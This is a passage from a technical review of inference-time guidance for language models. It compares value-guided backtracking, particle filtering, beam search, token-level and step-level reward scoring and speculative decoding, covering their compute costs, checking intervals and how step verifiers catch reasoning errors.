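The decoder can also choose a whole block at each move, which makes $T$ smaller. But it then has to sample enough candidate blocks to find a good one, which again takes more compute when the blocks are long.

If the final reward is itself only an estimate, no method can be sure of reaching the ideal distribution. A second theorem covers this case and requires the scores to be accurate only on average over the prefixes of good answers. Its guarantee is weaker. If VGB makes a number of moves proportional to $T^5$, most good answers will not be far rarer than they should be. Choosing the best of several VGB answers can therefore still find one with a high reward.

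Ordinary training may not meet even this weaker condition. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which only one string of bits is correct. If the string has 40 bits, a scorer can give zero to every prefix of up to 20 bits and be off by less than one in a million, because the true chance of success from any of those prefixes is that small. But the decoder then gets no guidance until it has guessed the first 21 bits, which has a chance of about one in two million. A low average error on the reference model's rollouts can be just as uninformative, because the prefixes that matter may rarely appear in them.

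### How well deleting text works

The table compares methods on the bracket opening described above. Momentum is a variant of VGB that changes direction less often. The last column shows the number of distinct correct answers among 3,000 completions.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
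| Best of 8, one-token blocks | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32, eight-token blocks | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was far more accurate than token-level guidance without losing variety, but it took 23 times as many steps. Adding momentum removed most of the extra steps. In a further test, VGB's bracket placement was closer to the ideal distribution than that of token-level guidance on all 12 openings, but the momentum version was no better than token-level guidance overall. All these experiments stopped at the first finished answer, a shortcut that the theorems don't cover.

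On this kind of task, token-level guidance usually made its first mistake early, often between the fourth and eighth of the 17 tokens. The average score dropped soon afterwards, so the decoder could have gone back well before the end. On the bit strings with late feedback, VGB found acceptable answers faster than token-level guidance at most stages of the scorer's training, despite its deletions.

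The results with a pretrained language model were more modest. Rohatgi and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write test cases for a Python function. VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 70, compared with 92 for token-level guidance, but the two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object or in variety. VGB was also more accurate when the learned scorer scored the final answers, but this advantage disappeared if the scorer used only the model's internal state at the latest token.

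The same model also had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The standard approach blocks each token that contains an "e", which can leave the model partway through a word it cannot spell without one. One story, for example, mentioned "two hamburgars". VGB could delete the start of such a word, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent.

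### When errors do not build up

Scoring errors also do not build up in one-way decoding if the scorer is exact for a goal other than the intended one, meaning that each prefix's score equals the average score of its continuations under the reference model. The decoder then samples exactly from the ideal distribution for that other goal, and the only error is the difference between the two goals on finished answers.

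The biased scorer in the letters example scores finished strings 10% too high if they end in a. A scorer that was exact for this mistaken goal would score a and b equally until the last letter, because earlier letters don't affect which one comes last. Only the last letter would be biased, so the distance from the ideal sampler would be 0.024 at any length. The error builds up in the original example because its prefix scores are inconsistent with one another.

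A scorer has this property if it divides a fine-tuned model's probability for a prefix by the untuned model's and is used to guide the untuned model. The fine-tuned model's probabilities for all continuations add up to its probability for the prefix, so the scores agree automatically. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why scorers derived from language models' probabilities have seemed to work better for token-level guidance than separately trained value functions.

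However, beam search can fail even when its scores are exact. Suppose a 20-bit string that starts with 1 always earns a reward of about 0.002. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, which happens in one of 1,024 random completions, and otherwise earns nothing. The average reward is higher after 1, so beam search discards every string starting with 0 by the midpoint unless it keeps more than 512 partial answers. Sampling with the same exact scores earns the full reward a third of the time.

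### Later theory and larger models

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure error by this disagreement between scores. If a prefix's score differs from the average score of its one-token continuations by at most a fraction $\eta$, one-way decoding is within a total variation distance of $2T\eta$ of its target. They conclude that such guidance is useful only when $\eta$ is below $1/(2T)$. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. In the letters example, $\eta$ is 0.05, so the bound reaches 1 after ten letters, but the actual distance is only about 0.06.

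They also prove that, in the worst case, the time any method needs grows at least as fast as $(1+\eta)^{2T/3}$, which is about 450,000 for $\eta=0.05$ and 400 tokens. This does not contradict VGB's main theorem, which assumes that no score is ever wrong by more than a fixed factor. Here, small disagreements at successive tokens can multiply until a score is wrong by a very large factor.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, studied a way to limit the build-up of errors without deleting text. Particle filtering extends many partial answers at once, and after each token it tends to copy those whose scores have risen and drop those whose scores have fallen. Their bound on the error is proportional to $T/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ partial answers of length $T$, so an answer twice as long may need four times as many partial answers to keep the same bound. But a computer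 can extend them in parallel, so the elapsed time grows only in proportion to $T$, compared with at least $T^2$ for VGB. The researchers also prove that with an imperfect scorer, any such method that never looks ahead needs more partial answers as $T$ grows, although the minimum they establish rises very slowly.

Golowich and colleagues tested particle filtering on competition mathematics with a Qwen2.5 model of about one billion parameters, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. With 32 partial solutions, it was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. But when they made the scores more or less extreme on ten problems, a larger measured error often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong solutions more effectively while also losing some correct ones. Losing correct solutions would be a serious error for a sampler that should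 reproduce every correct solution in proportion, but it does little harm when one correct answer is enough.

Others have extended VGB to different kinds of generator. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in text in any order, so the decoder can erase any token instead of only the last one. The paper leaves standard mathematics and programming tests to future work because good scorers for long texts are expensive to train. Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, apply the method to images and robot plans, where going back means adding noise again. With more computation, its image rewards kept rising after those of one-way methods had levelled off.

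Evidence from larger language models is indirect. Wang and colleagues found an advantage for 4,096-token blocks in their value-guided search, as expected if errors build up. However, they did not measure how the scorer's errors accumulated, and a scorer that judges longer passages more accurately would produce the same result.

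## What each design costs and how often checking pays

How often to check a model's output during decoding also depends on how many arithmetic operations each check takes and how long it makes the user wait. The number of operations determines how much hardware a provider needs. A design that uses few operations can still be slow, because a computer can process many candidates at once but has to finish each scoring round before it can select what comes next.

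### One answer, costed in every design

As an example, suppose a generator with 7 billion parameters writes a 600-token answer in 12 steps of 50 tokens each, and a scorer with 1.5 billion parameters evaluates it. A language model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it processes. This estimate leaves out the work of relating a token to earlier ones. According to a formula that Deng and Raffel use, that work adds a fraction $n/(12d)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens so far and $d$ is the width of the model's internal vectors. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the fraction is about 1% at 600 tokens and a third at 16,384.

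Without guidance, the answer takes 8.4 trillion operations, not counting the prompt. Token-level guidance with ten candidates adds ten scorer calls per token:

$$600\times\big(2\times 7\times10^{9}+10\times 2\times 1.5\times10^{9}\big)\approx 2.6\times10^{13}$$

That is 26 trillion operations if the scorer stores its earlier results, as RAD's does. If the scorer reprocesses the whole prefix every time, it handles 1 token per candidate at the first position and 600 at the last, which brings the total to about 5,400 trillion, roughly 200 times as much.

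Beam search with four partial answers and four continuations of each writes and scores 16 versions of every step, or 9,600 tokens. Best-of-16 writes and scores the same number. When the search that Chen and colleagues designed checks every third step, it writes two steps of each partial answer without alternatives and then compares four versions of the third, which halves the number of tokens written.

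| Design | Tokens written | Operations (trillions) | Scoring rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 600 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Token-level, whole vocabulary scored at once | 600 | 10 | 600 |
| Token-level, 10 candidates, stored results | 600 | 26 | 600 |
| Token-level, 10 candidates, prefix reread | 600 | 5,400 | 600 |
| Beam search, check at every step | 9,600 | 163 | 12 |
| Beam search, check at every third step | 4,800 | 77–82 | 4 |
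| Best of 16 | 9,600 | 163 | 1 |

The lower figure for every third step applies if the scorer reads only the steps it compares. The higher figure also includes the two steps before them, which the scorer needs to score the whole prefix.

Token-level guidance with stored results uses about a sixth as much computation as beam search, because trying another token takes only a call to the small scorer, while trying another step requires the large model to write it. But with 40 candidates and a scorer as large as the generator, token-level guidance would use more computation, at 344 trillion operations compared with 269 trillion for beam search. These totals don't measure which design gives better answers.

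Token-level guidance needs more scoring rounds than the other designs, interrupting the generator 600 times. If the scorer rates separate candidates, it must wait for the generator to propose them. A scorer that rates the whole vocabulary needs only the current prefix, so the two models can run in parallel. The gap in rounds widens for long reasoning. A 16,384-token solution needs 16,384 scoring rounds under token-level guidance, but only four with the 4,096-token blocks of Value-Guided Search.

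### Measured running times

The same arithmetic predicts how much token-level guidance should slow a model down. If the scorer has $P_s$ parameters, the generator $P_g$, and there are $k$ candidates, the work grows by a factor of

$$1+k\,\frac{P_s}{P_g}$$

For a scorer that rates the whole vocabulary in one pass, $k$ is 1. The table compares this prediction with measured times for ARGS, which scores each candidate separately, and FaRMA, which scores the whole vocabulary. The first row comes from Khanov and colleagues and the others from Rashid and colleagues.

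| Method and task | Scorer and generator (billions of parameters) | Predicted slowdown | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, OPT model | 0.125 or 0.35, and 2.7 | 1.5 or 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| ARGS, summaries | 1 and 1 | 11 times | 16 times |
| ARGS, dialogue | 2.8 and 2.8 | 11 times | 13 times |
| FaRMA, summaries | 1 and 1 | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| FaRMA, dialogue | 2.8 and 2.8 | 2 times | 2.5 times |
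| FaRMA, dialogue, small scorer | 1.4 and 2.8 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

Khanov and colleagues reported a slowdown of 1.9 times with a reward model much smaller than the generator, while Rashid and colleagues reported 16 times with one of the same size. The prediction explains most of this difference, although Rashid and colleagues' ratios are rough because they give times in whole minutes and their unguided runs took only two. A summary took 19.4 seconds with existing token-level methods and 2.99 seconds with FaRMA.

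A developer can therefore make guidance faster by using a smaller scorer or fewer candidates. Khanov and colleagues found that the smaller reward model worked about as well as the larger one, and that 10 candidates gave nearly the same reward as 40. For FaRMA on dialogue, halving the scorer's size cut the total time from five minutes to three, but average reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41, compared with 1.18 without guidance.

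GenARM also scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, so it should need as many operations as FaRMA if their scorers are the same size. Rashid and colleagues did not include GenARM in their timings.

Deng and Raffel calculated how much computation RAD's 124-million-parameter scorer adds with 20 candidates, but did not time it. The scorer multiplies the computation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The calculation leaves out the graphics memory needed to store and copy results for every candidate, which they say slows decoding.

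The low-compute guidance also reduced toxicity less on the larger model. At the same guidance strength, the average toxicity of the worst continuation fell from 0.384 to 0.148 for GPT-2 Large, and from 0.337 to 0.232 for LLaMA. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA and the scorer split text into tokens differently, and they recommend using a scorer from the same model family. That limits the savings from reusing one small scorer for every large model.

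Li and colleagues timed RAD and ARGS as a single method with 40 candidates per token. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method took 244 minutes to generate 100 replies, compared with 237 for best-of-20, 63 for TreeBoN and 48 for Cascade Reward Sampling. The methods ranked in the same order with LLaMA.

The reported time for best-of-20 is probably longer than it would be on hardware that is used efficiently. With LLaMA, a 128-token reply took about 141 seconds. If the model had generated all 20 samples in parallel, each step of 20 tokens would have taken more than a second, which is very slow for a model of this size, so it probably generated them largely one after another. Best-of-20 is easy to run in parallel, whereas Cascade Reward Sampling often has to reject one segment before it generates the next.

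In Rashid and colleagues' tests, Cascade Reward Sampling was faster than ARGS but much slower than FaRMA. It took 17 minutes for the summaries and 20 for the dialogue, while ARGS took 32 and 26 minutes and FaRMA took 5 minutes for each. Cascade Reward Sampling called the reward model less often than FaRMA, but it was slower because it wrote and rejected many segments. For each summary, it called the language model 305 times and the reward model 33 times, while FaRMA called each model 53 times.

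All these methods slow down every reply, whereas the models that Rashid and colleagues trained with DPO and PPO took two minutes, the same as the unguided model. Guidance therefore suits developers who change goals often or serve few replies per goal, while training suits those who serve many replies for one fixed goal.

### Checking every few steps

Chen and colleagues studied the checking interval directly. Their method, Variable-Granularity Search, keeps $B_1$ partial solutions and repeats a cycle. Each partial solution grows by $g-1$ steps without a check and then branches into $B_2$ versions of the next step. A verifier scores all $B_1B_2$ candidates, and the best $B_1$ continue. For a solution of $S$ steps with $T$ tokens each, the number of operations is

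$$C=2B_1\,\frac{S}{g}\Big[T\,(g-1+B_2)\,P_g+\alpha\,B_2\,P_v\Big]$$

where $P_g$ and $P_v$ are the parameter counts of the generator and verifier, and $\alpha$ is the number of tokens the verifier processes per check. The first term in the brackets is the cost of writing and the second the cost of checking.

In the worked example, raising $g$ from 1 to 3 reduces computation mainly because the generator writes alternatives for only one step in three. If either of the other two steps is bad, the search cannot replace it with a better version, so it can only drop the whole partial solution at the next check.

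Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, which treats each check as if the verifier processed a single token. Checking then accounts for about 0.5% of beam search's compute. If the verifier reads all 50 tokens of each new step, as in the worked example, its share is about 18%. Their accounting therefore understates the compute needed for frequent checks, although one of their reasons for the study was that verification takes a noticeable part of the running time.

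Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a medium or large compute budget, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier did best when checked every three steps. They report that its peak accuracy was about four points higher than with checks at every step, and that it reached about 88% with a quarter of the computation that checking every step needed to reach 87.5%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 7-billion-parameter verifier did best when checked every two steps, and checking only every four steps made it less accurate. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model without special mathematics training did best when checked at every step.

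A strong generator can usually write several correct steps in a row, so frequent checks find few errors. The verifier's scores also change little from one step to the next. With an 8-billion-parameter verifier, more than half of the score differences over two steps were below 1% of the full range. A score may stay flat because nothing important happened in those steps or because the verifier missed a mistake.

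Chen and colleagues then used 250 separate problems to choose the most accurate interval for each difficulty level and budget. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved. The fourth column shows results for a variant that runs several beam searches separately to keep the solutions varied.

| Solutions per problem | Best-of-$N$ | Beam search | Separate beam searches | Chosen interval |
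|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| 128 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| 256 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 90.4 |

The largest accuracy gain over beam search is 3.1 points, somewhat less than the reported four. The gain over the separate searches is at most 0.9 points, or four or five problems. The savings are more convincing than these gains, since the chosen checking intervals used 51% to 59% of beam search's computation. However, the method relies on knowing how hard a problem is, which MATH-500 labels but a user's question does not. It also keeps one interval for the whole solution, even if some parts are harder than others.

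The evidence on whether harder problems need more frequent checks is mixed. Within MATH-500, they did. At small budgets, problems in the two hardest levels often needed a check every one or two steps to keep accuracy no more than 5% below that of checking every step. But on 90 AIME problems, which are harder still, all three pairs tended to do better with less frequent checks at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that these problems benefit from wider exploration, or that the verifier's step scores are less reliable on them. The second explanation seems plausible, because frequent checks help only if the scores are reliable enough.

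Checking less often frees compute for a larger verifier or for more alternatives at each check. Chen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter verifier run every two steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter one run at every step. The larger verifier did worse at small compute budgets but reached a higher peak at large ones. Adding more alternatives per check improved results only a little.

But their accounting favours the larger verifier because it counts only one token per check. If it counted every token the verifiers read, running the larger verifier every two steps would take about 168 trillion operations in the worked example, slightly more than the 163 trillion for running the smaller one at every step. The larger verifier's higher peak still suggests that the quality of judgements matters more than their frequency when computation is plentiful, but its advantage at equal computation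 is probably smaller than it appears.

The best split of parameters between generator and verifier also depends on the search method. In beam search, a large generator with a small verifier consistently did better than the reverse. With separate searches, a small generator with a large verifier generally reached higher accuracy, perhaps because a wider range of solutions gives a good verifier more to choose from.

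### Tokens and steps under the same score

Most comparisons between token-level and step-level methods change both the scorer and how often it is applied. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) kept the scorer fixed and compared two versions of a search on 100 problems from MATH-500, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Both versions score each partial solution by the model's own confidence, which is the average log-probability of all the tokens written so far, and keep the four with the highest scores. The token-level version extends each of these with its eight most likely next tokens and chooses again after every token. The step-level version samples eight complete next steps for each and chooses again after every step.

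| Method | Correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Choosing after every token | 92% | 2,609 |
| Choosing after every step | 92% | 2,655 |

The two searches were equally accurate and wrote solutions of nearly the same length. With 100 problems, though, a real difference of a few points in accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

A further test by Huang and colleagues helps explain the result. Search branches that started at the ends of steps had an average similarity to one another of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for branches that started at random positions inside steps. Branching inside a step thus mostly produced different wordings of the same idea.

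This is evidence against choosing at every token when the score is the model's confidence and the goal is a correct, concise solution. It is weaker evidence about reward models. A model's confidence may not change much when it writes "+" instead of "−", but the output of a good value function would change a lot. A score for politeness or safety might also depend on a single word.

Huang and colleagues prefer the step version because it avoids tracking candidates at every token, but they do not give running times for either version. By their description, the step version does not necessarily use fewer operations. The token version runs the model once per token for each of the four partial solutions and takes the eight candidates from the probabilities this produces. The step version generates eight candidates for each step of each partial solution, so it generates eight times as many tokens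 at each position.

Stopping after every step also adds time in practice. When Huang and colleagues used the step version to write two of every eight practice solutions during training, training took 30.2 hours instead of 27.1. They attribute part of the extra time to repeatedly calling the text-generation software, which runs most efficiently when it writes a whole solution without interruption.

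### Letting a score call in a larger model

Step scores can also save computation when they are used to choose which model writes each step. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) has a small model draft a step and a step-level verifier score it. If the score is high enough, the draft is kept. Otherwise, a large model writes the step instead. The analysis assumes that the large model's expected score is at least as high as the small model's at every step.

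Suppose the models have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the verifier rejects 3 of the 12 steps in the worked example. The small model then writes 600 tokens and the large one 150. If writing time is proportional to model size, writing the answer takes 46% of the time the large model would need alone, excluding scoring. The saving disappears when the verifier rejects more than about nine steps. The large model must still read the accepted steps before writing the next one, but reading is much faster than writing, so the method saves more time than computation.

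The method's accuracy depends on which models it uses. *From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) compares it with SpecGuard, the alternative the paper proposes. The table shows the average percentage solved across four sets of mathematics problems. The small models had 1 or 1.5 billion parameters and the large ones 7 or 8 billion.

| Models | Large model alone | Small model, best-of-$N$ | Reward-guided | SpecGuard |
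|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 71.3 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5, general | 67.6 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3, general | 46.9 | 44.6 | 47.9 | 49.5 |

Reward-guided decoding matched the large mathematics model and slightly beat the large Llama model, but scored nearly three points below the large general Qwen model. A verifier that accepts weak drafts would cause such a loss.

SpecGuard uses no separate verifier. It samples several drafts of each step and picks the one most similar to the others. It accepts that draft if the small model gave every token a high probability and if the model's attention weights show that each token draws on the question or on earlier steps. Purohit and colleagues report about 11% lower latency than existing methods. Their comparison probably favours SpecGuard, since they ran the other method themselves and SpecGuard benefits from sampling several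 drafts where the other method samples one.

A fixed threshold can also waste calls to the large model, as *Arbitrage* (2025) points out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.5. On a very hard step, the draft scores 0.40 and the large model's version would score 0.42. On another step, the draft scores 0.60 and the large model's version would score 0.95. The decoder calls the large model for the first step, where it barely helps, and keeps the small model's draft for the second. *Arbitrage* proposes calling the large model when its expected advantage over the draft is large, which requires the decoder to predict that advantage before the large model has written anything.

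## Which errors each design catches and misses

A scorer can check for an error only after the model has written enough text to show it. A single token can show that a format is broken, but checking a calculation requires the whole step, and finding a contradiction requires at least two steps. Some answers contain no false sentence but are misleading as a whole, so the scorer needs the full answer to detect the problem. Before the necessary text exists, the scorer can only predict an error.

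If a program requires a reply containing only code and the model begins with "Sure", the first token breaks the format.

A wrong calculation takes longer to show. In an example from *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model had to add up the distinct prime factors of 1,092. It wrote the number as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, with a 7 in place of a 3, and answered 22 instead of 25. Multiplying out the finished line gives 2,548, so a verifier can find the mistake without reading further.

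Other errors lie in how steps relate to each other. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof in which one lemma shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow because the set could contain 1 and −2.

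Suppose someone with a stomach ulcer asks about headache pills. The model replies that ibuprofen works well, costs little and needs no prescription. Each statement is true, but the reply lacks a warning about ulcers. The model could still add the warning in its next sentence, so the omission is not an error until the reply ends.

| Text needed | Example | Scoring every token | Scoring steps or blocks | Scoring finished answers |
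|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | "Sure" before code | Can prevent the error | Drops the passage that contains it | Rejects the answer if another sample is clean |
| One step | 7 in place of 3 | Has to predict the error | Catches it once the calculation is complete | Catches it if the result is wrong or the verifier checks the working |
| Several steps | Misused lemma | Has to predict the error | Catches it if the verifier compares the step with earlier ones | Can compare all parts |
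| Whole answer | Missing warning | Has to predict the error | Has to predict the error | Can judge the complete answer |

Intervening during generation helps only if the scorer detects the error in time, while getting a correct result by scoring finished answers requires at least one sample without the error.

### Whether a few tokens decide the answer

Token-level guidance would be most valuable if single tokens, like the extra 7, often decided whether an answer succeeds. Ko and colleagues tested this with seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on 230 mathematics problems. Each model wrote one solution per problem. After every token, they sampled 64 completions to estimate the chance of a correct answer, $\hat p_t$. A cliff token is one that lowers this estimate by more than a margin for sampling noise:

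$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t>0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

The required drop is between 18 and 24 percentage points, depending on the two estimates. Of the 1,610 solutions, 358 contained cliff tokens, for a total of 709.

Ko and colleagues then took the wrong solutions that contained a cliff token and sampled new endings from just before and just after the first one. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school-level problems, 60% of the endings that started before the token were correct, compared with 23% of those that started after it. Across all seven models, the gap averaged about 28 percentage points on school-level problems and 20 on competition problems.

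A single token can therefore lower the chance of success, but some of the cliffs were probably noise. For one Qwen model on school-level problems, the difference on new samples was only two points, although every cliff had originally shown a drop of at least 18 points. That comparison covered only four solutions, but chance could also produce cliffs. At a steady success rate of 50%, a token that changes nothing would meet the condition about once in 300 times, and solutions can be much longer than 300 tokens.

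Ko and colleagues also compared success rates only every four tokens and found 41% of the cliff tokens, partly because the success rate often recovered within the same four tokens. They conclude that locating cliffs requires checking every token. But missing a drop that has already reversed does little harm to a decoder that chooses between blocks.

Cliff tokens did not determine the outcome either. About a third of the solutions that contained one still ended correctly. Other solutions failed without one because the model had little chance of success from the start. More than half of the smallest Llama model's wrong solutions never reached an 18% chance of success, so their chance could not fall by 18 points.

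### Scoring only the uncertain tokens

If the important tokens are rare, a decoder that could find them could skip most of its scorer calls. The usual way to find them is by entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Cascade Reward Sampling uses to decide where to end its blocks. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens included many words that direct an argument, such as "however" and "suppose". Word endings and parts of formulas usually had very low entropy.

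They then trained models by reinforcement learning on checked answers, using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens for updates. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this worked about as well as using every token. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME than it did with updates from every token.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Given the same prefix, the trained model preferred a different next token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and that token was almost always among the original model's five most likely. In another test, the original model wrote the solutions, except that the trained model chose the token wherever the entropy of the original model's next-token distribution exceeded 1.2. Accuracy matched the trained model's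 for one of four pairs of models, came close for another, and was substantially higher than the original model's for the other two.

These results suggest that if a decoder scored a few candidates at each uncertain position, the right token would usually be among them. The decoder would still need a scorer that could recognise that token. In this experiment the trained model was the scorer, and a developer who had that model would not need guidance.

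Entropy is also an imperfect guide. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) points out that models can be uncertain before words such as "the" because the sentence could still be structured in several ways, even when nothing important depends on the choice. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks real decision points in the reasoning or only the model's uncertainty.

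A more serious problem is that a model can be confident and wrong. In Ko and colleagues' data, the smallest Llama model was nearly certain of its choice at 9% of cliff tokens, and the largest Qwen model at 48%. The share grew with model size in both families. A decoder that scores only uncertain tokens would miss every cliff token where the model was nearly certain. The true shares may be lower, however, because roughly two thirds to three quarters of all tokens were near-certain choices, so tokens wrongly identified as cliffs would mostly be near-certain too.

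At the other extreme, 62% of the smallest Llama model's cliff tokens were less likely tokens picked by random sampling. A lower temperature would have avoided many of them without a scorer, but it would also have made the solutions less varied.

Two groups have directly tested guidance at uncertain tokens. In one of these tests, *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined one position, nearly always a highly uncertain one, in each of 500 solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and sampled 128 completions from every plausible next token. The success rates of the best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 points on average. Much of this gap may be noise, since the best and worst of five candidates that each had a true success rate of 50% would differ by about 10 points by chance.

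Still, a small scorer that reads the model's internal state could tell better candidates from worse ones slightly more often than chance. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 50%, the best version reached 58.7%, compared with 50.9% for the model's own probabilities. Yang and colleagues then used such a scorer to choose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions per solution. On 100 new problems, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, a gain of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3). Choosing at random among the same plausible tokens gave 51.8%, so the scorer may have contributed less than three points.

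In *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a step-level verifier picks among the most likely tokens whenever the top token's probability falls below a threshold. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two models fine-tuned on mathematics. ER-PRM is another step-level verifier.

| Verifier | School-level, Mistral | School-level, Llama | Competition, Mistral | Competition, Llama |
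|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 81.8 | 25.0 | 38.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 75.7 | 81.7 | 27.6 | 41.0 |
| ER-PRM | 75.1 | 81.6 | 27.8 | 38.6 |
| AdaptiveStep | 79.5 | 83.5 | 28.6 | 42.0 |

The two older verifiers slightly lowered accuracy on school-level problems, probably because they were trained to score prefixes that end with a finished step. AdaptiveStep's verifier was trained on prefixes that end at an uncertain token, the kind this decoder compares.

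The evidence favours scoring only a few uncertain tokens over scoring all of them, mainly because this needs far fewer scorer calls. But none of these experiments tested the same scorer both ways, so they do not show how many confident mistakes selective scoring misses.

### Finding the first wrong step

Step-level verifiers should be best at catching errors that are visible once a step is finished. They seemed to do well on ProcessBench, but only about a tenth of its questions are open-ended, and its solutions come from weak and medium-strength models.

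*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, rests on an earlier mistake, or relies on a result without enough justification. The table shows scores for finding the first error on both tests, on the same scale. The ProcessBench score for DeepSeek-R1 comes from Feng and colleagues.

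| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | – | 8.4 |

Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. Their published averages imply that the large Qwen verifier, when it had to judge every step, passed about 90% of the correct steps but caught only about 22% of the wrong ones. A search guided by this verifier would rarely lose a good step but would keep most of the bad ones. The same calculation implies that GPT-5 passed about 94% of the correct steps and caught about 79% of the wrong ones.

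Newer models find more errors. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This found about 90% of the wrong steps. The figure is not comparable with the scores in the table because it doesn't count false alarms, which also accumulate over repeated runs. If each run had an independent 2% chance of flagging a correct step, at least one of eight runs would flag it about 15% of the time.

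One method reduces false alarms by having a language model rewrite the proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then check them one at a time. On Hard2Verify, this found about as many wrong steps as checking the original text, with fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, it also found more of the errors.

A module is closer in size to a lemma than to a line, and it states exactly which earlier results it may use. The method caught the misused lemma about signs because those results were stated. But the method starts from a complete proof, so it is better suited to selecting among finished answers than to guiding a search that has to choose after every line.

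### Mistakes that the model later corrects

A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct answer. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a Qwen model's chance of solving an AIME problem fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither drop occurred at the miscalculated number. The chance rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

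An estimate of 0.16 means that about one completion in six would end correctly, and this solution was one of them, so the recovery doesn't mean the estimate was bad. A verifier that checks correctness so far has a harder task than a value function because it must identify which earlier lines the model has abandoned.

Corrections can also mislead a scorer that learns from outcomes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that "wait" and "alternatively" were more common in solutions that ended wrong, apparently because models use them when trying to repair faulty reasoning. A scorer could therefore learn to give "wait" a low score, and token-level guidance would then suppress the word even where it would begin a correction. Comparing completions from the same prefix avoids this problem because, after a mistake, continuations that begin with "wait" would usually succeed more often than those that don't.

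Later text can help a verifier judge an earlier step. BiPRM, one of the verifiers that Zheng and colleagues survey, reads a solution backward as well as forward so that later steps inform the scores of earlier ones. This works for a finished solution, but a decoder scoring unfinished text has no later steps to use.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models sometimes reach the right answer, then continue reasoning and end with a wrong one. An outcome verifier can reject the wrong final answer, but it cannot recover the earlier correct one.

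### Harm and dishonesty

Harmful text varies as much as faulty reasoning does, and it can be as short as a one-word insult. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which steering only at uncertain tokens greatly improved alignment while changing little about how the model writes.

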